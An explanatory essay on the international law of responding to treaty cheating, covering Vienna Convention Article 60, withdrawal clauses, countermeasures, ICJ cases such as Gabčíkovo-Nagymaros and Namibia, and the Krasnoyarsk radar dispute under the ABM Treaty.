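# Material Breach or Withdrawal: The Legal Responses to Cheating on a Treaty

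## Article 60 and withdrawal clauses: the rules for each

A state that believes another party is cheating on a treaty has two main legal ways out. It can claim a breach serious enough to justify suspending or ending the treaty, or it can leave under the treaty's withdrawal clause, if there is one. A state that claims a breach has to say what the other party did, while a state that withdraws usually does not have to accuse anyone and often does not have to give reasons.

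Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) governs claims of breach. The Convention sets general rules for making, interpreting, suspending and ending treaties. A conference in Vienna adopted it in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980. It binds only the states that have joined it, and only for treaties they concluded afterwards. But Article 4 preserves any rule that would bind states anyway as customary law, the unwritten law that arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. Disputes over older treaties, or with states that never joined, can therefore still involve the same rules.

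Suspension pauses a treaty, wholly or partly. Termination ends it for all its parties. Withdrawal is one party's departure, which ends a treaty between two states but usually leaves a treaty with more parties in force for the rest, as Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* (2012). Under Article 42, a state may take any of these steps only on grounds provided by the treaty or the Convention, and suspicion of a treaty partner is not one of them.

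### What counts as a material breach

Article 60 covers only a material breach, which its third paragraph defines in two forms. The first is a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow, as when a state declares, without legal grounds, that it will no longer comply. The second, which matters more for cheating, is the violation of a provision "essential" to achieving the treaty's "object or purpose".

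The word "essential" describes the provision, not the violation. If a treaty bans a class of missile and also requires each side to file a yearly data report, building a single banned missile violates the provision for which the treaty exists, so even a small programme can be a material breach. A late report is also a violation, but the accuser would have to show that the reporting duty is itself essential, which is easier if the reports are the only means of checking the ban. Under the definition, neither the violator's intent nor the amount of military advantage it gained affects whether a breach is material.

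*The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and International Law* (Schwelb, 1964) quotes a slightly wider earlier draft from 1963, which covered provisions essential to "any of the objects or purposes" of a treaty. As an exception, the final text bars a state from responding to a breach by suspending the protections that humanitarian treaties give to people, such as prohibitions on reprisals against them.

### Who may respond, and how

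When one party to a treaty between two states commits a material breach, the other may invoke it as a ground for terminating the treaty or suspending all or part of it. The treaty stays in force until the injured state acts, and that state may well prefer to keep it despite the breach. The option of partial suspension is an advantage over withdrawal, because under Article 44 a withdrawing state must leave the whole treaty unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise.

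When a treaty has three or more parties, the response to a breach depends on who is acting. If all the parties other than the violator agree, they may suspend the treaty in whole or in part, or terminate it, either toward the violator alone or among all the parties. Article 60 allows termination of a multilateral treaty for breach only with this unanimous agreement, so one dissenter can block it.

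A party that the breach specially affects may act alone, but it can only suspend the treaty, and only between itself and the violator. Suppose a state diverts a river in violation of a treaty among all the states along the river. The neighbour whose farms run dry can stop performing its duties toward the diverting state, and the treaty remains in force as before among the others.

This remedy is of little use where a state cannot stop performing toward one party while still performing toward the others. Disarmament treaties are the standard example. A state that has promised four others not to build a missile cannot build it and still keep its promise to three of them. For such treaties, Article 60 also lets any party except the violator suspend the treaty with respect to itself, which means toward everybody, if a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party"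 as to further performance.

The need for this option was already apparent in October 1963, when, according to Schwelb, a delegate asked the UN General Assembly's legal committee for a right to suspend a treaty's application after a breach. Schwelb reasons that the delegate must have meant suspension toward all parties, because the draft at the time already covered suspension toward the offender. The option eventually adopted still allows only suspension, and no single party to a multilateral treaty can terminate it under Article 60, however grave the breach.

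### Notice, objection and delay

One danger is that a state will make a false or convenient accusation of breach. Humphrey Waldock, the British lawyer who prepared the drafts for the International Law Commission (the UN body that develops and codifies international law), worried about a state asserting a breach and "constituting itself the judge of the validity of its own assertion". In the *Second report on the law of treaties*, Waldock (1963) proposed tying the right to invoke a breach to a procedure and putting the burden on the party that wants to be free of the treaty.

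Articles 65 to 68 contain the procedure that states finally accepted. The accusing state must notify the other parties in writing of the measure it proposes and its reasons. It must then wait at least three months after they receive the notice, except in cases of special urgency. If no party objects, it may carry out the measure by sending a formal instrument. Unless the head of state, head of government or foreign minister has signed it, the other parties may ask for proof of the sender's authority. The accusing state can revoke the measure at any time before it takes effect.

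If a party objects, the parties must seek a solution by the peaceful means in Article 33 of the UN Charter, which include negotiation, inquiry, mediation, arbitration and going to court. If twelve months pass without a solution, any of them may ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation, in which five conciliators hear both sides and propose a settlement. The conciliators have a year to report. Their report, including any conclusions about the facts, does not bind the parties.

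So under the Vienna Convention, conciliators can examine a breach claim but cannot issue a binding decision on it. The Convention reserves compulsory access to the International Court of Justice for disputes about peremptory norms, the few rules from which no treaty may depart, such as the ban on genocide. A dispute under Article 60 reaches a court only if the parties have accepted the court's jurisdiction in some other way. No article sets a date on which an objection lapses. If the accused state rejects the conciliators' report, an accuser that has completed the whole procedure still has only a recommendation and a disputed claim.

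Article 65(5) relaxes the procedure by allowing a state that never sent a notice to send one in response when another party demands performance or alleges a violation. A state that stopped performing without notice can therefore raise the other side's breach later, as a defence.

Under Article 45, a state loses the right to invoke a breach if, once it knows the facts, it expressly agrees that the treaty remains in force or its conduct amounts to acquiescence. Waldock explained that a state might otherwise learn of a breach, carry on as before, and raise it much later, when it wanted to escape the treaty for quite different reasons. Under his own stricter draft, a state would have lost the right merely by accepting benefits under the treaty or enforcing its obligations after learning of the breach. Even a government that kept inspecting its partner while it investigated would have lost the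 right. The acquiescence test is more lenient, and a government that protests regularly while it goes on performing has a good defence, though its position is weaker if it says nothing for years, perhaps to protect an intelligence source.

Termination, under Article 70, releases the parties from further performance but does not affect existing rights and liabilities, so a state still owes compensation for violations it committed before the treaty ended. Suspension, under Article 72, releases the parties from performing toward each other while it lasts and leaves the rest of their legal relationship unchanged. Both sides must also refrain from acts tending to obstruct the treaty's resumption, but how far that duty reaches in arms control is unclear. A state that has suspended a missile ban may presumably test a missile. It is much less clear whether it may deploy several hundred, which would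 make returning to the ban very difficult.

### Leaving under the treaty's own terms

Article 54 allows a party to withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 presumes that no party may withdraw, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A state withdrawing on either ground must give twelve months' notice. The Commission had trouble agreeing on which treaties carry an implied right. Helfer reports that Waldock thought disarmament treaties, like peace treaties and treaties that fix boundaries, should continue indefinitely if they have no exit clause.

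Most treaties have a withdrawal clause. In a random sample of 142 agreements that Helfer cites, 60 per cent contained one, although more than half of the security agreements did not. States also use these clauses more often than is commonly thought. Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counts more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. The typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs that names the treaty and the date and gives no explanation. Many arms control treaties, however, require the departing state to give its reasons.

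Many of the rules that govern Article 60 do not apply to withdrawal under a treaty's own exit clause. Article 65 covers a state that invokes a ground "under the provisions of the present Convention", which, on the natural reading, excludes a right that the treaty itself confers. The other parties may object, but their objection does not start the twelve-month period after which a dispute can go to conciliation. The rule on acquiescence does not apply either, because Article 45 lists the grounds it covers and exit clauses are not among them. A government that has tolerated a violation for ten years may therefore have lost its claim under Article 60 but can still withdraw under the exit clause.

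Every party must keep performing the treaty during the notice period, which runs from a state's announcement that it is withdrawing until the withdrawal takes effect. The departing state remains liable for breaches it committed before or during that period. Helfer sees these rules as a check on states that would quit and immediately do what they had promised not to do. The rules also protect a state that suspects cheating, since its partner cannot escape liability for an old violation by leaving.

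### The supreme interests clause

Most arms control treaties use the same withdrawal formula, which dates from ten days of bargaining in Moscow in July 1963. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted no withdrawal clause. Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation, called one "absolutely essential" and warned that Senate approval might be impossible without it, according to the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*.

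The Soviet side then offered a withdrawal clause based on "extraordinary circumstances". Harriman objected that this could mean almost anything and asked for a narrower condition, that a nuclear explosion had occurred in one of the prohibited environments. Gromyko refused, saying that such wording would single out some state as a possible violator. Lord Hailsham, for Britain, asked whether the Soviet side would reject any reference to a nuclear event, even one that implied no violation. "Yes, indeed!" Gromyko replied, adding that broader language would cover explosions anyway and that everyone would understand this. The State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19* records the exchange.

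Washington told Harriman to hold firm. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, the Soviet version would produce a "totally illusory arrangement" that any party could cancel on 90 days' notice for any reason. On 20 July Harriman offered to give up the word "violation" if "nuclear explosion" could stay (State Department, *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*). Two days later the parties were working from the Soviet text, and Harriman thought they could settle the matter without changing the Russian wording (State Department, *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*).

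The House of Commons heard the agreed withdrawal clause on 25 July, as recorded in Hansard (1963), the official record of the British Parliament. Each party, "in exercising its national sovereignty", may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events "related to the subject matter of this ..." have jeopardised its country's supreme interests. It must give the other parties three months' notice. The Americans got their link to the treaty's subject, but in general wording that mentions neither explosions nor violations. This exit clause, the most widely copied in arms control, does not mention cheating because one side insisted on leaving it out.

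Later treaties kept the formula and often added a duty to explain. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited United States and Soviet missile defences, required a departing state to set out in its notice the extraordinary events it relied on. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has a similar requirement.

Abram Chayes, the State Department's chief legal adviser at the time of the Moscow talks, later wrote that every element of the test, including whether the events were extraordinary and the interests supreme, is "referred exclusively to the unilateral decision of the withdrawing party". Helfer quotes the passage with approval. Lawyers call such a condition self-judging because the state that relies on it decides for itself whether the condition is met. Secretary of State Dean Rusk likewise told the Senate in 1963 that the United States "need answer to no tribunal" when it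 used the clause. Schwelb thought this correct, but only for the withdrawal clause. Other disputes about the test ban could still go to the UN or to a court whose jurisdiction the parties had accepted.

Schwelb nevertheless rejected the "anarchic idea" that a state may leave a treaty whenever it likes, according to a student note in a Michigan law journal, *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*. On this view, each party interprets the clause for itself but must decide in good faith. McLachlan, writing about a different kind of treaty in *The Assault on International Adjudication and the Limits of Withdrawal*, likewise argues that international law restricts a state's freedom to leave because withdrawal affects other states' interests.

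The two camps disagree less than they seem to. In *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, Joyner points out that the words "if it decides" in that treaty's withdrawal clause come before the whole list of conditions and so govern all of it. Joyner also accepts a duty of good faith, which requires the withdrawing state to be sincere and not to act on a pretext. Other states may criticise the decision but cannot overrule it. Joyner cites the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 as evidence from practice. President George W. Bush spoke of a changed world and the need for missile defences, but named no specific event that had jeopardized American interests. No state, including Russia, challenged the legal validity of those reasons.

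That silence is weaker evidence than Joyner suggests, because Russia had little to gain from a legal argument it could not take to any tribunal. The text is better evidence, and it supports Chayes on who decides and Schwelb on how they must decide. But because good faith tests only the withdrawing state's honesty, a government that sincerely but wrongly believes its partner has cheated can lawfully withdraw under the supreme interests clause. The same mistake would defeat a claim under Article 60, which requires an actual breach.

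### Does a withdrawal clause displace Article 60?

A treaty's withdrawal clause might seem to leave no room for Article 60, because the parties negotiated how to leave and fixed a notice period, and lawyers generally prefer the specific rule to the general one. Article 60(4) appears to partly support this view, since the article's rules are "without prejudice" to any term of the treaty "applicable in the event of a breach".

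The argument fails on the wording. A supreme interests clause applies when extraordinary events occur, and a breach is at most one example. Gromyko's remark that everyone would understand the clause to cover explosions is the best evidence for the argument, because it suggests that the negotiators had violations in mind. Even so, the words "without prejudice" preserve the treaty's provision but do not cancel the general rule. Article 42 also supports this reading, because it allows a party to end or suspend its obligations by applying the treaty "or" the Convention.

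The American negotiators of 1963 shared this understanding. In guidance sent to Moscow over Rusk's name, the State Department told Harriman that a state has no right to withdraw unless another party violates the treaty, international law recognises an exception, or the treaty itself provides for withdrawal. The guidance lists violation and the exit clause as separate grounds. The Vienna Convention did not yet exist, so this is not an interpretation of Article 60(4), but it is good evidence that the United States, which had insisted on the clause, did not think it was giving up its remedy for breach.

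To displace Article 60, negotiators must write a provision that deals with breach, such as one that sends every accusation to a commission and forbids suspension until the commission has reported. A right to withdraw does not displace it on its own. A state that has both routes may choose between them or use both at once, as the United States did with its 2019 notices.

### Countermeasures

A state may want to stay in a treaty and bring its partner back into compliance. It can then take countermeasures, which fall under a separate body of law, the law of state responsibility. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, such as withholding treaty performance, that a state takes in proportion to another state's breach to make that state comply again. Article 73 of the Vienna Convention expressly leaves questions of state responsibility open, so countermeasures are available independently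 of Article 60.

The International Law Commission set out the usual conditions for countermeasures in 2001. The injured state first calls on the other to comply. It gives notice and offers to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. Its response must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible, and it must resume performance once the other side complies. The breach need not be material. The main legal difference from suspension is that the treaty remains fully in force, so the injured state still has a duty to perform but is excused for not doing so. If it was wrong about the original breach, its countermeasure is itself a breach.

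### An invented case, by date

Suppose states A and B have a treaty banning a type of missile. Both have joined the Vienna Convention, and the treaty has a supreme interests clause that requires six months' notice. On 1 January 2030 A discovers that B has built the missile. A spends January checking its evidence, then notifies B that it is claiming a material breach and proposes to terminate the treaty. If B receives the notice on 1 February and does not object, A may end the treaty from 1 May.

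B is far more likely to deny everything. The dates then run as follows.

| Date | Step under Articles 65 and 66 |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2030 | B receives A's written notice |
| 1 March 2030 | B objects |
| 1 March 2031 | Twelve months have passed without a solution; A asks the Secretary-General to start conciliation |
| 30 April 2031 | Last day for A and B to appoint two conciliators each |
| 29 June 2031 | Last day for those four to choose a chair |
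| 29 June 2032 | Last day for the commission's report |

If the states and their conciliators miss both deadlines for appointments, the Secretary-General makes them, and the report may come as late as 27 October 2032. Either way, A will have waited at least about two and a half years for an opinion that B may ignore. But five people will have heard both sides on whether B built the missile, and both governments and the Secretary-General will have their report.

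If A had used the withdrawal clause on 1 February 2030, the treaty would have ended on 1 August. Under the 1963 clause, which requires three months' notice, it would have ended on 1 May, the same day as it would have after an unopposed claim of breach. B could not have stopped the withdrawal, and nobody would have had to establish whether the missile existed. A would keep any claim for B's earlier violation, but would need a forum willing to hear it.

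If A used countermeasures, it might call on B on 1 February to destroy the missile, then withhold its own data reports and refuse B's inspectors from 1 March. A would do better not to build a banned missile in reply, since that is hard to undo. If B destroyed its missile in September, A would have to readmit the inspectors.

If C, D and E are also parties to the treaty and E is B's ally, A, C and D may want to terminate it, but E's refusal immediately prevents unanimity. C, which is within range of the missile, can claim to be specially affected and suspend the ban toward B. C would gain little, because building a missile would still violate its obligations to A, D and E. A's best argument is that B's breach has radically changed every party's position, which would allow A to suspend the ban toward all four other parties. A would therefore have to notify all four, and an objection from E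 alone would start the same timetable to June 2032.

Withdrawal takes no longer with five parties than with two, so A leaves the treaty on 1 August 2030. The treaty stays in force among the others. B must still observe the ban toward C, D and E, and they can keep demanding an answer about the missile. A, which found the missile, no longer has a right under the treaty to demand one.

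## What the International Court of Justice required of states claiming a breach

Unlike a conciliators' report, a judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, binds the states in the case. The Court has seldom ruled on a claim under Article 60. When Greece raised one in a case that ended in 2011, Judge Simma counted only two earlier occasions (Simma (2011), in *Separate opinion of Judge Simma*). A breach ended a legal relationship in one of the three cases, and the state that relied on Article 60 lost in the other two.

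### The dams on the Danube

In September 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build dams, locks and power stations on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. Each would pay half the cost and take half the electricity. The larger power station would stand at Gabčíkovo, on a bypass canal in Czechoslovakia, and the smaller at Nagymaros in Hungary. A dam at Dunakiliti, also in Hungary, would send the river into the canal, so neither state could run the system alone. The treaty had no withdrawal clause, and the International Court of Justice later found no sign that the parties had meant to allow withdrawal. Hungary could therefore leave only on the grounds provided by the general law of treaties, as *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)* (1997) explains.

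The project drew intense criticism in Hungary, much of it about the environment. In May 1989 the government stopped work at Nagymaros, and in October it abandoned the site. Czechoslovakia had by then spent heavily on its own share. It repeatedly asked Hungary to resume work, without success, and then turned to Variant C. This substitute would dam the river on Czechoslovak territory, about ten kilometres upstream of Dunakiliti, and feed the canal without Hungary. Construction began in November 1991.

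In April 1992 the Commission of the European Communities offered to chair a committee of experts, provided that neither government prejudiced the outcome in the meantime. Czechoslovakia welcomed the committee but refused to stop building. Its prime minister wrote that there was still time to reach agreement before the river was dammed, which he expected by 31 October. On 19 May Hungary sent a note terminating the treaty effective 25 May, six days later. Czechoslovakia began damming the Danube on 23 October.

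### Why Hungary's claim failed

Hungary defended its notice on five grounds, and the Court rejected them all. Four did not involve cheating: a state of necessity, impossibility of performance, a fundamental change of circumstances, and new environmental law. The fifth was material breach, which Hungary argued in several ways.

Some of Hungary's complaints concerned violations of other treaties and of general international law. The Court replied that such violations may justify countermeasures, but that only a material breach of the treaty itself allows a state to terminate it. Hungary also accused Czechoslovakia of refusing to negotiate over environmental safeguards. The judges did not find enough evidence of this, and observed that Hungary had made negotiation harder by stopping its own work.

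The Court agreed with the main accusation, that Variant C violated the treaty, but only from October 1992, when Czechoslovakia diverted the water. Until then Czechoslovakia had been carrying out works on its own territory that it could still have abandoned, and the judges distinguished such preparation from the wrongful act. No breach had occurred by May, so Hungary's notice was "premature".

The Court strictly required a breach that had already happened. By May 1992 Czechoslovakia had been building for six months, had refused to stop, and had said roughly when it would close the river. Hungary correctly predicted the closure, but a prediction did not meet the Court's requirement. The judges held by 14 votes to 1 that Hungary had no right to abandon its works, but by only 9 to 6 that Czechoslovakia was entitled to proceed to Variant C in November 1991, according to The Slovak Spectator's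 *The Hague duel* (1997).

How early a state can claim a breach of an arms treaty depends on which steps the treaty prohibits. If the treaty bans only the deployment of a missile, a state cannot yet claim a breach when its partner digs the foundations of a launch site. If it also bans production and testing, the state can act much earlier.

Hungary could not easily have cured the problem by sending a second notice in November. The International Court of Justice added that Czechoslovakia had put Variant C into operation as a result of Hungary's "own prior wrongful conduct". It cited a 1927 judgment of its predecessor, which held that a state cannot rely on another's failure to perform if it illegally prevented the other from performing. Hungary had therefore prejudiced its right to terminate, and would have done so even if Czechoslovakia had already violated an essential provision by the time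 of the notice.

The principle applies when the complaining state's own breach led directly to the one it complains of, as Hungary's had led to Czechoslovakia's. It does not limit complaints to blameless states. An accused state could not rely on it merely by pointing to an unrelated violation by its accuser, but it might have an argument if it could show that it had built a missile because its treaty partner had built one first.

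The Court also found largely against Czechoslovakia. It noted that Czechoslovakia could have terminated the treaty when Hungary abandoned the works, though that would not have finished the dams. Slovakia, which inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split in 1993, argued that Variant C was at least a lawful countermeasure. The judges accepted that it responded to a wrongful act and that Czechoslovakia had first called on Hungary to comply. But they found it disproportionate, because Czechoslovakia had taken between 80 and 90 per cent of the river's water for its own use and benefit.

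Hungary's last argument was that a treaty both sides had repudiated could not survive. The Court feared that if it accepted mutual violation as grounds for release, either party to a treaty could set it aside unilaterally by pointing to the other's breaches. According to the International Court of Justice's press summary, *Case concerning Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the treaty was still in force five years after Hungary's notice, and the judges called on both countries to carry it out while taking account of what had changed since 1989.

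### Does the procedure bind states outside the Convention?

Hungary and Czechoslovakia joined the Vienna Convention only after concluding their treaty, so the International Court of Justice could apply the Convention's rules to the treaty only where they were also customary law. The court itself took the view that Articles 60 to 62, on the grounds for ending a treaty, reflect custom "in many respects". It was more guarded about the procedure in Articles 65 to 67, noting that "Both Parties agree" that these articles "at least generally reflect customary international law", even if they do not codify it, and that they include some procedural rules derived from the duty to act in good faith.

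That sentence records what Hungary and Slovakia thought. The Court neither contradicted them nor adopted the statement as its own finding. It then quoted its 1980 opinion on an agreement between Egypt and the World Health Organization, in which it had said that periods of consultation and notice "necessarily vary" from case to case and that states should settle them by negotiating in good faith. A fixed minimum of three months is hard to reconcile with that passage. The judges also did not hold that six days was too short. They mentioned the six days, observed that Hungary had suffered no injury from Czechoslovak acts on either date, and confirmed that the termination was premature. They did not decide how much notice Hungary would have owed after a real breach.

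Some lawyers nevertheless treat the question as settled. *Material Breach and its Exception* (Chatinakrob, 2018) concludes that Article 65 is customary law, citing this judgment and a 2017 arbitral award between Croatia and Slovenia. But it presents the judgment's words about custom as the Court's own and omits that they describe what the parties agreed on. The arbitral tribunal referred to Article 65 when it decided that it could rule on Croatia's attempt to end an arbitration agreement, but the award offers little support because both states are parties to the Convention, which bound them whether or not its procedure is custom.

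On the opposing view, the procedural steps bind only the states that accepted them by joining the Convention. The best argument for this is Article 66, which provides for conciliation and, in disputes about peremptory norms, compulsory access to the Court. States can create these procedures by treaty, but it is difficult to see how custom could create them, since the Court has no jurisdiction over a state that has not consented. So whatever Hungary and Slovakia agreed, Article 66 cannot all be customary law.

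Taken to its limit, though, this view would let a state outside the Convention exercise the customary right to respond to a breach without first notifying the accused state, which is close to the danger that worried Waldock. Simma notes that a party withholding performance in a national legal system can expect a judge to check its reasons, but between states there is often no judge, so the right becomes "prone to abuse". Simma would confine all treaty-law responses to a breach to Article 60 and its procedural conditions. But Simma was writing about two states that had joined the Convention, and does not say what duties other states have.

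The 1997 judgment best supports a position between the two. Custom probably requires a state to give notice of its claim and consult in good faith for a period that suits the case, while the three-month minimum and the conciliation procedure bind only parties to the Convention. The difference matters for arms control because the United States is not a party, according to *Some Remarks on the US Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2020), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. A treaty partner could criticise the United States for refusing to talk, but could not require it to enter conciliation.

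### The mandate for South West Africa

A claim of breach succeeded in the case of Namibia, then called South West Africa. After the First World War, the League of Nations entrusted this former German colony to South Africa under a mandate that required it to govern for the benefit of the inhabitants and to report on its administration. In 1966, after demanding compliance for more than twenty years, the UN General Assembly declared that South Africa had failed in its obligations and that the mandate was over. South Africa stayed, and the Security Council asked the Court what legal consequences followed.

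The International Court of Justice (1971) treated the mandate as an agreement with the character of a treaty and applied the definition of material breach in Article 60, although the Convention did not enter into force until nine years later. It held that the General Assembly had validly exercised a right to terminate for "deliberate and persistent violation". South Africa objected that nothing in the League's founding treaty allowed anyone to revoke a mandate. The Court answered that general law provides a right to terminate for breach even if a treaty does not mention one, and that this right must be presumed to exist for every treaty, except for provisions protecting people in humanitarian treaties. This supports the view that Article 60 remains available when a withdrawal clause does not mention breach.

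Two further objections resemble those an accused state would raise today. The first was that the General Assembly had acted as judge in its own cause. The Court disagreed because the UN, as the League's successor in supervising mandates, had authority to pronounce on South Africa's conduct, an authority that a single state lacks when it accuses its treaty partner.

South Africa also argued that finding a breach required a detailed factual investigation. The judges thought this unnecessary because South Africa had refused to submit reports and accept supervision, an essential part of the mandate, as the Court's earlier rulings had already established. They did not have to determine how South Africa had treated the population. The same approach could work for an arms treaty, because it is far easier to prove that a state turned inspectors away than to prove what it was hiding. The accuser would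 still have to show that inspection was essential to the treaty's purpose.

The judges advised, by 13 votes to 2, that South Africa's presence was illegal and that it must withdraw, according to the summary in the International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971). An advisory opinion does not bind as a judgment does, and the facts were unusually favourable.

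### Greece's defence in 2011

Greece tried to use Article 60 as a defence. In an Interim Accord of 1995, it had promised not to object if the country now called North Macedonia applied to join international organisations under a provisional name. At the 2008 NATO summit in Bucharest, Greece objected to North Macedonia joining the alliance. North Macedonia sued under a clause that gave the Court jurisdiction over most disputes about the Accord.

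Greece mainly denied any violation. In the alternative, it argued that North Macedonia had broken the Accord first. It initially told the Court that it was not seeking to suspend the Accord, but later said that Article 60 justified a partial suspension. It had sent no notice beforehand, but claimed that it needed none because it was answering an accusation, a situation covered by Article 65(5). North Macedonia replied that it had not heard of any suspension before the litigation.

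The International Court of Justice's *Application of Interim Accord* (2011) examined the facts without deciding whether Greece could skip the notice. The court placed the burden of proof on Greece as the party alleging the breach. Greece had to prove that a breach had occurred before the summit and that its objection was a response to that breach. It accused its neighbour of negotiating in bad faith, printing hostile history textbooks, tolerating billboards with an altered Greek flag, and renaming the airport in its capital. All of these accusations failed. Greece proved only that one of its neighbour's army regiments had displayed a prohibited symbol in 2004, and the neighbour ended that use the same year, after Greece complained.

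The Court held that this incident was not a material breach, and that Greece had not shown that its objection four years later was connected to it. The Court found, by 15 votes to 1, that Greece had violated the Accord. Simma wrote more bluntly that nobody responsible in Athens had thought of the objection as a response to a breach until lawyers had to defend it.

The ruling leaves some doubt about minor violations. The test in Article 60 is whether the provision is essential, but the Court referred to the "incident" and did not say whether the ban on the symbol was inessential or the display was too trivial. Chatinakrob cites several writers who think that a trivial breach of even an essential provision might not count as material. A single banned missile is hardly trivial, but a missile that exceeded a range limit by a few kilometres on one test flight might provoke this argument.

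### Proving a breach of an arms treaty

Suppose that state A, in the hypothetical missile dispute, could take B to court. A would have to prove that B had the missile before A sent its notice in February 2030, and that the treaty prohibited having it. A would also need records from the time showing that it acted because of the missile, and this would be easier to show if it had complained openly and early. Finally, it would have to answer any charge that its own violations had pushed B into building the missile.

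Much of this proof would be secret. Nobody in the Danube case doubted that the dam existed, and the judges spent four days in April 1997 visiting the area. But states hide missile programmes, and the accuser may know of one only from satellites, intercepted messages or an informant. Evidence given to the Court also goes to the other side, so a government may prefer to lose the legal argument to protect its source.

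A case also needs the consent of both states. When Hungary first applied to the Court in October 1992, it acknowledged that there was no basis for jurisdiction, and the case could go ahead only because Hungary and Slovakia signed a special agreement the following April. Neither the United States nor Russia accepts the Court's jurisdiction in general, and their bilateral arms treaties have left disputes to commissions of their own officials. Aljahni (2020) argues that no one can determine the legality of the American and Russian suspensions of the INF Treaty without evidence for each side's accusations, and that arbitration, mediation or a court might settle the matter, but the accused government would have to agree to an inquiry into its own weapons.

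The Security Council or the General Assembly can request an advisory opinion without the accused state's consent, as the Council did over Namibia. But in a factual dispute about a weapon, the judges could not compel an inspection, and they would lack the kind of earlier rulings that had settled the essential facts about South Africa.

States wait a long time for a judgment even when both agree to go to the Court. Hungary and Slovakia took two years after signing their special agreement to settle how to share the Danube's water in the meantime, and the judgment came more than two years after that.

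## The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–1991: a breach claim without withdrawal

In 1983 the United States found that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty did not allow one. American officials complained for six years but never took the claim to a court or other outside body. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation.

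### Where a radar could stand

The ABM Treaty of 1972 prohibited each side from defending its whole territory against ballistic missiles. Such a defence needs interceptors and large radars to track incoming warheads. A state can deploy interceptors fairly quickly, but the radars take years to build. The negotiators restricted the radars so that neither side could prepare a nationwide defence without giving the other several years' warning.

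Both sides also needed radars to warn them of an attack. Article VI(b), quoted in full in Nitze and Timbie's *Briefing Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President*, permits each side to deploy new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar there can detect incoming missiles but is poorly placed to direct a battle over the interior. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 465 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory that included missile fields, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

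The two governments agreed on where the unfinished radar was but disagreed about its purpose. The Soviet government said it would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed large radars to do anywhere. American analysts thought it was mainly meant to detect and track missiles, though American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether it could also direct a missile defence. William Webster, the director of the CIA, later offered President Ronald Reagan a fairly innocent explanation: the Soviet warning network had a gap, and the stretch of border where the treaty would have allowed the radar was wasteland. But an early-warning radar in the interior violated the treaty even if the builders had only wanted a more convenient site.

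### The findings and the commission

The treaty had its own forum for such complaints, the Standing Consultative Commission, where delegations from the two governments met about twice a year. American officials asked there for a halt to construction in 1983, according to a secret report described in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985). They went on to raise the issue of the radar eight times by mid-1988. The commission had no independent members, so it could not find against the Soviet Union without Soviet agreement. Its proceedings were also confidential, according to a British minister, who told the House of Lords that the Americans had not received a satisfactory answer (Hansard, 1986).

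The public findings were therefore American, and they became firmer. A report to Congress in January 1984 said that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty (Reagan Library (1984)). Reagan dropped the qualification in his February 1985 *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*. The administration reaffirmed the finding that December and again in March 1987, when Reagan (1987), in a message of the same title, noted that the radar's exterior had appeared complete in 1986. The Senate voted 93 to 2 in February 1987 to call the radar a clear violation, and the House agreed by 416 to 0 in May.

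In an internal note of December 1986, Katayev (1986), a Soviet official who worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee, also agreed that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inward. Soviet diplomats nevertheless kept giving the space-tracking explanation for almost three more years.

The Soviet Union made its first concessions in the autumn of 1987. It let a delegation from Congress visit the site on 5 September, and on 23 October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told Secretary of State George Shultz that construction would stop for a year. In *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives*, Reagan (1987) wrote that the visitors had seen nothing to change the American assessment, and that the remaining work was indoors, which made it hard to tell whether it had stopped.

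Reagan had already retaliated by abandoning other agreements. In May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer observe the limits on offensive missiles in the two SALT agreements, mainly because of Soviet violations. Neither agreement legally bound the United States, because one had expired and it had never ratified the other. The United States kept the ABM Treaty, which was still legally binding.

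### The argument over two words

The ABM Treaty required a review every five years, and the third was due by October 1988. That June, twenty senators, including Bob Dole and John McCain, urged Reagan to use the review to declare a material breach. Reagan put the question to senior officials on 6 July, and the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* record what they said.

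They all accepted that the violation was serious. Government experts also agreed that the radar rule was essential to the treaty, according to a briefing paper Powell sent Reagan before the meeting (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*). The legal disagreement was about timing. General Robert Herres, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said there could be no material breach until the radar "goes on the air". Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, held a similar view. Most of the other agencies replied that the rule existed to preserve years of warning, and that the Soviet Union had already used up some of them by building the radar. Attorney General Edwin Meese compared the violation to a burglary, which is still a crime if the burglar climbs in through a window and out again.

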